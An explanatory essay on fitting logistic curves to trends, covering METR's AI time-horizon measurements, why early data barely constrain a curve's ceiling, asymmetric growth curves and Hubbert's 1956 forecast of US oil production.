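# Fitting logistic curves to AI progress, and how the fits fail when a new technique starts a second curve

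## Logistic curves and the AI trends they are fitted to

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a chart of some measure that has risen quickly for years. Forecasters want to know whether the measure will keep rising and, if not, at what level it will stop. Extending the past growth rate assumes that the rise will continue, so it gives no final level. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential, slows steadily and levels off at a ceiling, so fitting one to the data gives both a date for the slowdown and a final level. How far to trust these estimates depends on what the chart measures and why its growth should slow at all.

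The formula for the value y at time t is

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling where y levels off. The early growth rate r sets how fast y grows while still far below K. With r = 1 per year, y multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and with r = 0.69 it roughly doubles. The midpoint t0, also called the inflection point, is when y reaches half of K and its absolute growth is fastest. Here is the curve for K = 100 and r = 1 per year, next to an exponential that starts the same way but never slows.

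| Years from midpoint | Logistic curve | Growth factor over the past year | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 2.3 | 36.8 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 1.5 | 272 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 1.2 | 739 |

The logistic curve's yearly growth factor falls in every row, so its relative growth slows from the start. Its absolute growth speeds up until the midpoint, so growth can look fastest on a chart just as the curve turns. Two years before the midpoint, the logistic value is 11.9 and the exponential value is 13.5, a gap that ordinary measurement noise can hide, but four years later they differ by a factor of eight.

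The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the equation behind the curve in 1838, as an account of population growth:

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

An epidemic shows where the factors come from. In a closed town of 10,000 people where nobody recovers, each infected person meets others at a steady rate, so new infections rise with the number already infected, which is the factor y. But a meeting can spread the disease only if the other person is still healthy, and the factor in brackets is the share of people who are. With 100 people infected, 99% of meetings can spread it. With 5,000 infected, half can, and with 9,900, only 1% can. The epidemic slows because fewer healthy people are left to infect. K is the town's population, which anyone can count before the epidemic starts.

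For AI, both factors have to be argued for. Self-reinforcing growth is fairly easy to argue for, since better models earn money that pays for larger ones and also do some of the work of AI research. It is harder to identify what the growth would use up. Candidates include training text, electricity, investors' money and easily found ideas. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, choose cost, arguing that the gains from more data and larger models flattened once further scaling became prohibitively expensive. But a budget is a looser limit than a town's population, because it can grow and because chips get cheaper. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expect limits on computing power to slow their trend and the automation of AI research to speed it up. They add that a future general AI could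 technically have an infinite score on their measure, in which case K would not exist. Logistic fits to AI therefore mostly use the curve's shape without an established mechanism behind it. The shape may still turn out to be right, but K has to be estimated from the data points alone because nobody has measured the limit independently.

### Three kinds of series

The most straightforward series is compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train or run AI models, or the hardware capacity available for it. It is measured in physical units with a true zero, so a doubled figure means a doubled quantity. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who found that the compute used in training had doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or more than tenfold a year. Compute is an input, so forecasting it does not by itself predict what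 the models can do.

A capability index combines an AI model's results on many tests into a single score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The index uses a method from item-response theory, a family of statistical techniques also used in school exams, to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together from the pattern of results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can merge many tests because its score isn't tied to anything outside them, but that this also makes the score hard to interpret.

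Such a scale has no natural unit or zero, so 166 does not mean 2% more capability than 162. But the ratio of two slopes is the same whatever the unit or zero. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of one such ratio, 1.9, for Anthropic's scores on an index called AECI. A fitted ceiling of, say, 180 would be much less useful, since nobody could say what a model at 180 can do.

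Time horizons are meant to fix that. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled human takes, in minutes or hours.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The procedure has five steps.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set held 170. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds; another, converting data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes; the longest take many hours.
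2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no usable timings, it relies on expert estimates.
3. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, with software that lets it use tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
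4. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of task length.
5. The length at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve in step four has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and four-fifths of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

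A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours, so Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is too loose when it describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish faster, so it also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. Success rates vary even among tasks of similar length, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating every task as a coin toss. On tasks close to its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

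METR therefore fits two kinds of curve, and only one is logistic. The logistic curve in step four relates one model's success rate to task length. Its ceiling is 100% success by definition, and its midpoint is the horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the S-shapes in METR's charts of individual models do not imply that progress will level off.

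METR forecasts from the other curve, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. Fitting a straight line amounts to assuming a constant doubling time. In the original paper, the line ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025, and the doubling time was 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240).

Even without a ceiling, the forecast depends on the start date of the data used in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These equal growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold per year.

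In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that soon looked too low. In January 2026 the record time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 in case the faster recent pace was real. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

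### Hours or doublings

METR's straight-line fit has no ceiling. A forecaster who suspects there is one has to decide whether to fit a logistic curve to the time horizon in hours or to its logarithm, which rises by a fixed amount with each doubling. These are different hypotheses, even when both curves level off at the same horizon. Ge and colleagues chose hours.

Suppose the time horizon starts at GPT-2's 2 seconds and has a ceiling of 16 hours, which is 28,800 times longer, or 14.8 doublings. If the horizon in hours follows a logistic curve, the midpoint is at 8 hours, one doubling below the ceiling, but if the number of doublings since GPT-2 follows one, the midpoint comes after 7.4 doublings, at less than six minutes.

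A logistic curve in hours keeps an almost constant doubling time until late. At an eighth of the ceiling, its relative growth rate is still 87.5% of r. After the midpoint of a logistic curve in doublings, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the slowdown would show on METR's chart long before the end. Steady doubling is therefore good evidence against a curve in doublings that has passed its midpoint, but very weak evidence against a ceiling in hours that is a few doublings away. If the speed-up in doubling since 2023 is real, a single logistic curve in hours can't explain it, because the relative growth rate of such a curve only falls.

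The choice of scale also determines how much each model influences the fit. Ge and colleagues fitted their single curve by minimising squared errors in hours. On METR's original task set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and the first GPT-4 about 5, so a 10% miss on the newer model adds more to the total error than a 100% miss on GPT-4. The early years therefore have little effect on the fit. METR's regression uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model.

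Using logarithms also means that an error multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves METR's line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ceiling stated in hours would have the same uncertainty.

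Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of task length aren't necessarily equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. This is a serious objection to claims about the midpoint of "AI progress", because stretching the scale moves the midpoint. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about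 hours on a stated set of tasks, because later measurements can still prove that forecast wrong.

A further possibility affects every scale, including compute. The formula describes one process running down one supply, and a new technique can open another. A second curve is growth that comes from a new technique and has its own start, speed and ceiling. Where the two kinds of growth simply add up, the total is

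y = K1 / (1 + exp(−r1(t − t1))) + K2 / (1 + exp(−r2(t − t2)))

With r2 = 1 per year, the second term is still below 2% of its final size four years before its midpoint, and it is zero before anyone uses the technique, so a fit to the earlier data cannot detect it. M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast of US oil production followed a single curve, which did not include the oil that horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing added after 2008. In AI, a second curve may come from reasoning models, which learn, largely by trial and reward, to work through a problem in written steps before answering. The first reasoning model arrived in late 2024, and Ge and colleagues give reasoning its own logistic curve, which they multiply by the older one.

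## What early data can and cannot fix in a logistic fit

Data from early in a logistic rise determine the early growth rate r quite well but contain very little information about the midpoint t0 and the ceiling K. This follows from the logistic formula. Below, p = y/K is the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached.

### How faintly the ceiling shows in early growth

The exponential that a logistic curve starts out along is E = K · exp(r(t − t0)). Dividing the full formula by it gives

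y / E = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t − t0))) = 1 − p

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, it lies a fraction p below the exponential it started as. At 5% of the ceiling the gap is 5%, which errors of 5% or 10% in the readings will hide. The gap is even harder to see in practice, because the forecaster has to estimate the original exponential from the same readings, and a slightly slower exponential accounts for most of the gap. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), a study of tumour growth, therefore classes the ceiling as non-identifiable from early data, meaning that very different ceilings would produce practically the same readings.

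Dividing Verhulst's equation by y gives the proportional growth rate, r(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached. This rate has halved by the midpoint. A series that doubles every four months at the start has a doubling time of 4.4 months at 10% of the ceiling, 5.7 months at 30%, 8 months at the midpoint and 20 months at 80%. Because the proportional rate can only fall, a rise in it rules out a single logistic curve whatever the ceiling, but noise makes this test less reliable too. With errors of 5% in each reading, the growth rate measured between two readings one doubling apart is uncertain by about 10%, which is as large as the whole slowdown at a tenth of the ceiling, so it takes a run of readings to show a real change.

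Two logistic curves with the same r follow the same exponential at first if K · exp(−r · t0) is equal for both. Multiplying the ceiling K by m therefore delays the midpoint t0 by ln(m)/r. With a four-month doubling time, r is 0.173 per month, so a tenfold higher ceiling delays the midpoint by 2.303/0.173, or about 13 months, and a hundredfold higher one by about 27 months. Forecasters who disagree widely about the ceiling may therefore disagree by only a year or two about when growth peaks. For the same reason, raising the estimate of recoverable oil by a third delayed Hubbert's forecast peak by only about five years. Estimating the ceiling from the midpoint is much less reliable, since each four-month error in the midpoint changes the estimated ceiling by a factor of two.

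Errors in the growth rate, r, do similar damage. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* that these errors affect the estimated ceiling exponentially. If the midpoint comes 24 months after the first reading and the estimate of r is 5% too high, the implied ceiling is 23% too high.

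### An illustration with invented data

The following made-up series illustrates how the range of plausible ceilings narrows. The true curve has a ceiling of 100 and doubles between readings while it is far below that ceiling. Its values are 0.39, 0.78, 1.54, 3.03, 5.88, 11.1, 20, 33.3, 50, 66.7 and 80. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5% gives readings of 0.40, 0.77, 1.59, 3.27, 5.81, 11.0, 21.6, 34.6, 48.8, 68.5 and 78.2.

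Each fit minimises the sum of squared errors in the logarithms of the readings. A ceiling counts as fitting well if the best curve with that ceiling has a sum no more than 3.84 × 0.05² above the overall minimum, which is the usual 95% test.

| True curve has reached | Readings | Best-fitting ceiling | Ceilings that fit well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of ceiling | 6 | 53 | 25 to infinity |
| 33% | 8 | 113 | 73 to 260 |
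| 50% | 9 | 93 | 75 to 124 |
| 80% | 11 | 97 | 88 to 109 |

At 11%, the data are consistent with both a series that is about to stall and one that will never slow. A ceiling of 25 would put the midpoint half a doubling time ahead, while a plain exponential misses the six readings by about 4%, which is within the noise. The growth rate is already fairly secure. Across all these ceilings, the early growth factor per reading varies only between 1.95 and 2.13, with lower ceilings giving faster growth. A curve that starts faster must slow earlier to pass through the same points, so the two errors compensate for each other in the fit.

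By the midpoint, the highest acceptable ceiling is about 1.7 times the lowest, and at 80% it is about 1.2 times. Another draw of random errors would shift all these numbers, and larger errors would widen the ranges. Forecasting is also easier in this example than in practice, because the data come from a logistic curve and the size of the errors is known.

### What larger simulations found

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker generated data along S-curves, added random deviations, and tried to recover the original curves. They varied both the size of the errors and the share of the curve that the data covered. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports some 35,000 such fits and tabulates the uncertainty in all three parameters. The rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling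 will be within 20% of the estimate with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence level as 95%, so it is safer to treat the rule as approximate.

The rule often reassures people who fit these curves, but it only starts to apply around the midpoint. A forecaster who wants to know whether the midpoint is near can't assume that the data already cover half of the curve. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), which collects passages from Modis's 1992 book *Prediction*, also reports the link between slower growth and a higher ceiling shown in the example above.

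Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a smaller and harsher experiment. The true ceiling was 1, and each data set had 16 points at random times, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting software failed to converge with data up to 12% of the ceiling, and also with data up to the midpoint. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to 95%, they still ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

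These results look much worse than Modis's, largely because of the errors Cook chose. An error of 0.05 is 5% of the ceiling but more than seven times the earliest values, which are below 0.007, so the first points carry almost no information. The failure to converge also depends partly on the software. A reader of the post replaced the fit with a Bayesian one, which starts from a loose prior range for each parameter and therefore always returns an answer. Increasing the data to 10,000 observations from the same left tail mostly improved the estimate of the growth rate, which was already easy to estimate. It came out between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1), but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined.

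Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues also used a Bayesian fit in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). They sampled five points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Much of this accuracy comes from their prior, which allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, all equally likely, and so had an average of 1, the true ceiling. The paper also notes that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the average suggests.

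Epidemiologists have the same problem when they forecast the final size of an outbreak. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated epidemics along a nearly logistic curve with a final size of 20,000 cases, 500 times for each setting. Data from before the peak in new cases were enough to estimate the growth rate precisely. For the final size, the 95% interval typically spanned more than a factor of ten until the data came near the peak or passed it. With noisier counts, the interval could widen as the curve began to slow, then shrink sharply once the data included cases from after the peak. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports a similar pattern for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

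Estimates near a turning point can also move in both directions. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted the second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto with data up to successive dates. The turning point came on 24 May, and data up to 25 May gave an estimated maximum of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first interval.

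### Error measures and the fit to past data

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as a large error. As with time horizons, fitting in the original units gives the highest readings most of the weight, while fitting in logarithms gives equal percentage misses equal weight. In the invented series, a fit in the original units would give a 5% miss on the last reading about 38,000 times the weight of a 5% miss on the first. Such unequal weighting is reasonable if every reading has the same absolute error, as in Cook's simulation, because the early values are then mostly noise.

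If errors are proportional, fitting in levels discards useful information about early growth. Estimates of time horizons are closer to this case, since their intervals widen in proportion to the estimate. Fitting in logarithms uses the early points to estimate r more precisely, which helps to locate the ceiling. But old data can distort the fit if the growth rate has changed. Suppose a series doubles slowly for years, then quickly, and the last few readings dip slightly. A fit in logarithms may find no ceiling, because the series as a whole bends upwards on a log scale. A fit in levels gives the slow years little weight and may treat the dip as saturation. It is therefore worth checking that two fits used the same measure of error before comparing their ceilings.

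Faranda and colleagues showed how much can depend on a single recent point. They fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Dropping days from the beginning changed the forecasts much less than dropping days from the end. They then replaced the latest count with random values whose standard deviation was 20% of that count, and repeated the fit 100 times each for the UK, France and Italy. The UK was at an early stage, and its curves spread so widely that the forecast was uninformative. Italy was further along, and its forecasts were less scattered. Changing a point at the start or in the middle had little effect.

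All of their French fits had an R² above 0.99, even though the forecasts differed greatly. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation in a smooth, rising series. The confidence bands didn't show how uncertain the forecasts were either, since they were about as thin as the plotted lines. Such a band reflects the scatter around the chosen curve, so it can be very narrow even when the curve's forecast is wrong.

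The invented series has the same problem. Over its first six readings, the curve with a ceiling of 53 typically misses by 2.6%, while the curve that produced the data typically misses by 3.6%. A curve can fit better by following the noise as well as the signal, and early on the noise is large enough to make the wrong ceiling fit best. Karami and colleagues found that narrow intervals can be wrong even with much more data. Across all their models, 104 combinations of parameter and setting ended with narrow intervals, but in 27 of these the nominal 95% interval contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

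Modis argues that every fitting program errs in the same direction, flattening the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, usually one that weights recent points heavily. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues describe a similar bias, in which early estimates tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly.

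The bias is only a tendency, since the estimate at 33% in the invented series was too high. Still, it gives reason to suspect a fit that puts the turning point at roughly today's date. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* finds this pattern in official forecasts of solar power and in a Wharton team's fit to AI time horizons. METR avoids logistic trends for its horizons partly because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

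### Curves that are not symmetric

The logistic curve slows down after its midpoint in exactly the way it sped up before it. Nothing guarantees this symmetry in real growth. The Richards curve relaxes it with one more parameter, β:

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − (y/K)^β)

With β = 1, this is the logistic equation. With a larger β, growth stays close to exponential for longer and then stops more abruptly. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), which compares models of tumour growth, gives the two limits. As β goes to infinity, the curve becomes an exponential that stops abruptly at its ceiling. As β approaches 0, with the growth rate suitably rescaled, it becomes the Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling very gradually.

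Even passing the inflection point, where absolute growth peaks, does not fix the ceiling unless the curve's shape is known. The peak comes when y/K equals (1 + β)^(−1/β), which is 50% of the ceiling for the logistic curve, 58% for β = 2 and 37% for the Gompertz curve. Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that absolute growth has just peaked, with y at 50. The ceiling is then 100 if the curve is logistic, 87 if β = 2 and 136 if it is a Gompertz curve.

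The curves also differ in how early they slow. A Gompertz curve's proportional growth rate is a constant times ln(K/y), so it falls by two-thirds as y rises from a thousandth to a tenth of the ceiling K. A logistic curve's rate falls by only about 10% over the same range. Early data therefore contain much more information about the ceiling if growth follows a Gompertz curve, and a long run of steady doubling is good evidence that it doesn't. When β is high, early data contain even less information about the ceiling than in the logistic case.

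Sandberg and colleagues construct an extreme example in which growth is exponential up to half of the ceiling and then begins to slow. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish them. They also simulate two epidemics in populations containing two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge strongly. If the people infected first differ from the rest, early cases can be of little use for predicting how the disease will spread later.

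With limited data, fitting β along with the other parameters can be unreliable, because a change in β can compensate for a change in r. Many researchers therefore fix β at 1, which makes the estimates more precise but may make them wrong. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, generated cell-growth data with β = 2 and fitted logistic curves to them. The fits were excellent and each gave a narrow range for the growth rate. But the estimated rate depended on how many cells the simulated experiment started with, even though the true rate was always the same, so a researcher comparing two such experiments would have reported a biological difference that did not exist.

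The choice of curve also matters with real data. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) reports fits of all three curves to the same data from a coral reef. The growth timescale was 712 days with the Gompertz curve, 400 with the logistic and 259 with the Richards.

### A firm ceiling still assumes no new growth

With data up to 80% of the ceiling, the estimated range for the ceiling in the invented series is quite narrow, at 88 to 109. If a new technique appears after the last reading and adds a second curve with a ceiling of 200, the total will level off near 300. The first estimate was correct for the process that produced the data, and more readings or smaller errors would only have narrowed the range around 100.

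Modis accepts a version of this limit, saying that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning all the types of events that occurred during the period the data covers. If competitors launched strong products throughout that period, another launch is no reason to doubt the forecast, but a nuclear war would be. This condition is sensible, but the forecaster must decide what counts as the same type of event. A new drilling method might be one more improvement in a long series or the start of something different, and the forecaster can't tell which from the fitted curve.

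In epidemics, a new source of growth can matter quickly. Toronto's first wave of SARS levelled off in late March 2003, and cases began to climb again about a month later. In 2020, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* used a Richards curve to forecast a total of about 1.76 million COVID-19 cases in the United States, 99% of them by mid-July. The country eventually reported more than 100 million, most of them in later waves.

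## Hubbert's forecast of US oil production

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production was still rising. According to *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), it had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and more slowly since then. By the end of 1955 the country had produced 52.5 billion barrels, about half of them in the previous 16 years.

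Production data from this part of a rise contain little information about the ceiling, so Hubbert took the ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the country could yield. He used the production record only to work out when the peak would come.

### From a recoverable total to a peak year

Hubbert's method had two conditions. First, production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, after passing through "one or several maxima". Second, yearly production P is the rate of change of cumulative production Q (P = dQ/dt), so the area under a graph of P up to any year equals the oil produced by then. The area under the whole curve is the recoverable total, which is all the oil the region will ever produce.

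For the total, Hubbert began with an estimate by Lewis Weeks of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey that the land area of the United States would yield 110 billion barrels under the production practices of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion, partly because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore oil based on government estimates, which made 150 billion. As a check, he took the geologist Wallace Pratt's estimate of 170 billion barrels for all petroleum liquids and subtracted the share that was not crude oil, which left 144 billion.

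Hubbert found the peak year by fitting this area onto graph paper. Each grid rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels, so the whole curve could cover only six, and past production already filled a little more than two. Production was still rising, so the peak had to come later and be higher than the 1955 rate of 2.4 billion barrels a year. But it had to come soon, because even with no further growth the remaining 97.5 billion barrels would have lasted only 40 years. Much of that oil also had to be left for a long decline, since depleted fields produce oil ever more slowly. Hubbert concluded that almost any curve within these limits had to peak at about 1965.

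Hubbert then supposed that the estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, an amount equal to eight fields the size of the East Texas oil field. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels moved the predicted peak only to about 1970.

The 1956 paper gives no formula for either curve, and Hubbert drew the one that peaks in 1970 by hand. Richard Duncan, in a letter published in Oil & Gas Journal as *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, points out that this curve is not symmetric about its peak, whereas a curve derived from the logistic equation would be. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, finds that Hubbert had specified the logistic curve by 1959.

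Analysts now use the name Hubbert curve for the bell-shaped curve of yearly production that results when cumulative production follows a logistic curve. With Q as the growing quantity and K as the recoverable total, Verhulst's equation becomes

P = r · Q · (1 − Q/K)

Production peaks at r · K/4, when half of the total is gone (Q = K/2). A later reconstruction of the 1956 forecast uses an early growth rate r of 6% a year. For 200 billion barrels, this gives a peak of 0.06 × 200/4, or 3 billion barrels a year. The same growth rate also accounts for the gap between the two peak years, since a ceiling one-third higher delays the midpoint by ln(4/3)/0.06, or 4.8 years. But for the lower total of 150 billion barrels, the reconstruction gives a peak of 2.25 billion a year, less than the country was already producing, so Hubbert's hand-drawn curve must have gone higher.

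### Estimating the total from the production record

Hubbert later tried to estimate the total himself instead of using other people's figures. His logistic fit to cumulative production from 1911 to 1961 gave 170 billion barrels. In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the physicist Alfred Cavallo repeated that fit with a range of fixed totals. R² was between 0.9946 and 0.9991 for every total from 150 to 600 billion barrels. It was highest for 150 billion, which put the peak in 1964. In 1962, that date looked implausibly early because the country was producing 7.1 million barrels a day and its wells could have produced another 3.6 million.

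Cavallo concludes that the amount of oil in the ground cannot be inferred from past production, and that Hubbert's choice needed support from independent estimates. Those estimates gave it mixed support. Of 14 made between 1956 and 1961, seven lay between 145 and 200 billion barrels and four between 300 and 600 billion.

In a 1982 paper Hubbert used a simpler way to get the total from production data. Dividing the equation above by Q gives

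P/Q = r · (1 − Q/K)

A graph of P/Q against Q is then a straight line. It starts at r on the vertical axis and reaches zero when Q equals K, so a forecaster can estimate the total by extending a line through the points to the horizontal axis. Suppose a region has produced 50 billion barrels and is producing 2.25 billion a year, so P/Q is 4.5%. Later it has produced 100 billion and is producing 3 billion a year, so P/Q is 3%. The ratio has fallen 1.5 percentage points over 50 billion barrels. At that rate, it will fall the remaining 3 points over another 100 billion, which puts the total at 200 billion.

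Early in a series, the same calculation is very sensitive to errors in the data. The table shows the estimated total for this region when the second production figure is 5% too low, correct, or 5% too high.

| Cumulative production at the two readings (billion barrels) | 5% too low | Exact | 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 110 | 200 | 1,910 |
| 50 and 100 | 186 | 200 | 217 |

The true ratio falls only from 5.7% to 5.4% between 10 and 20 billion barrels, so a 5% error in one reading can nearly cancel the fall or nearly double it. More readings help, but the fit still has to estimate the slope from a small change in a noisy ratio.

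The method did well on US data from a later stage. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* fitted the line to data from 1942 to 1970 for the 48 states other than Alaska and Hawaii, which gave a total of about 196 billion barrels. The method did much worse on world data. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* reports a total of 1,740 billion barrels from figures up to 2016, with a strong correlation of −0.91 between P/Q and Q. Producers had already extracted 1,423 billion barrels by then, and proven reserves were another 1,707 billion, so the estimate was too low by at least 1,390 billion.

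A test on simulated data was more favourable to Hubbert's approach. Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, built a computer model of world oil and applied the approach to the data it generated. It could estimate the total accurately as early as twenty years before the peak, while a method based on geological analogy overestimated it. This result applies to real oil only to the extent that the simulated industry developed as the real one did. Hubbert himself argued that past production already reflected steady technical progress, so a curve fitted to it allowed for further progress at the same pace. This resembles Modis's condition that the future bring only the types of events already in the data.

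### Production from 1956 to 2008

Production peaked in 1970, the later of the two peak years Hubbert forecast. The next table compares actual production with the reconstructed curve for 200 billion barrels (r = 6%, peak in 1970). The actual figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*, converted from barrels per day to billions of barrels per year.

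| Year | Reconstructed forecast | United States | Without Alaska and Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 1985 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2008 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The peak was about 17% higher than the reconstructed forecast. Production then fell until 1976, rose as new fields in northern Alaska came into use, and reached a second, lower peak in 1985. A sympathetic account in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, notes that the 1956 estimate did not include Alaska. Without Alaska, production stayed within about 10% of the curve from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, then began to decline more slowly than forecast. Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, puts output in 2000 at 2.3 times the forecast. That ratio fits the curve for 150 billion barrels much better than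 the one for 200 billion.

By the end of 2008, the United States had produced roughly 198 billion barrels of oil, close to Hubbert's higher total for all the oil it would ever produce. This estimate adds yearly production data from the U.S. Department of Energy to Hubbert's 52.5 billion barrels, with the missing years 1956 to 1959 interpolated. Alaska had supplied about 16 billion of those barrels. The country was still producing 1.8 billion barrels a year, so it would have passed Hubbert's higher total within about two years even if production had kept falling instead of rising from 2009.

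Few people dwelt on these misses while production was falling. The peak had come as Hubbert forecast, even though the US had so much spare capacity in 1962 that a peak within ten years seemed absurd to most people. Cavallo calculates that to have proportionally as much in 2004, the world would have needed 44 million barrels a day of idle capacity on top of the 80 million it was producing.

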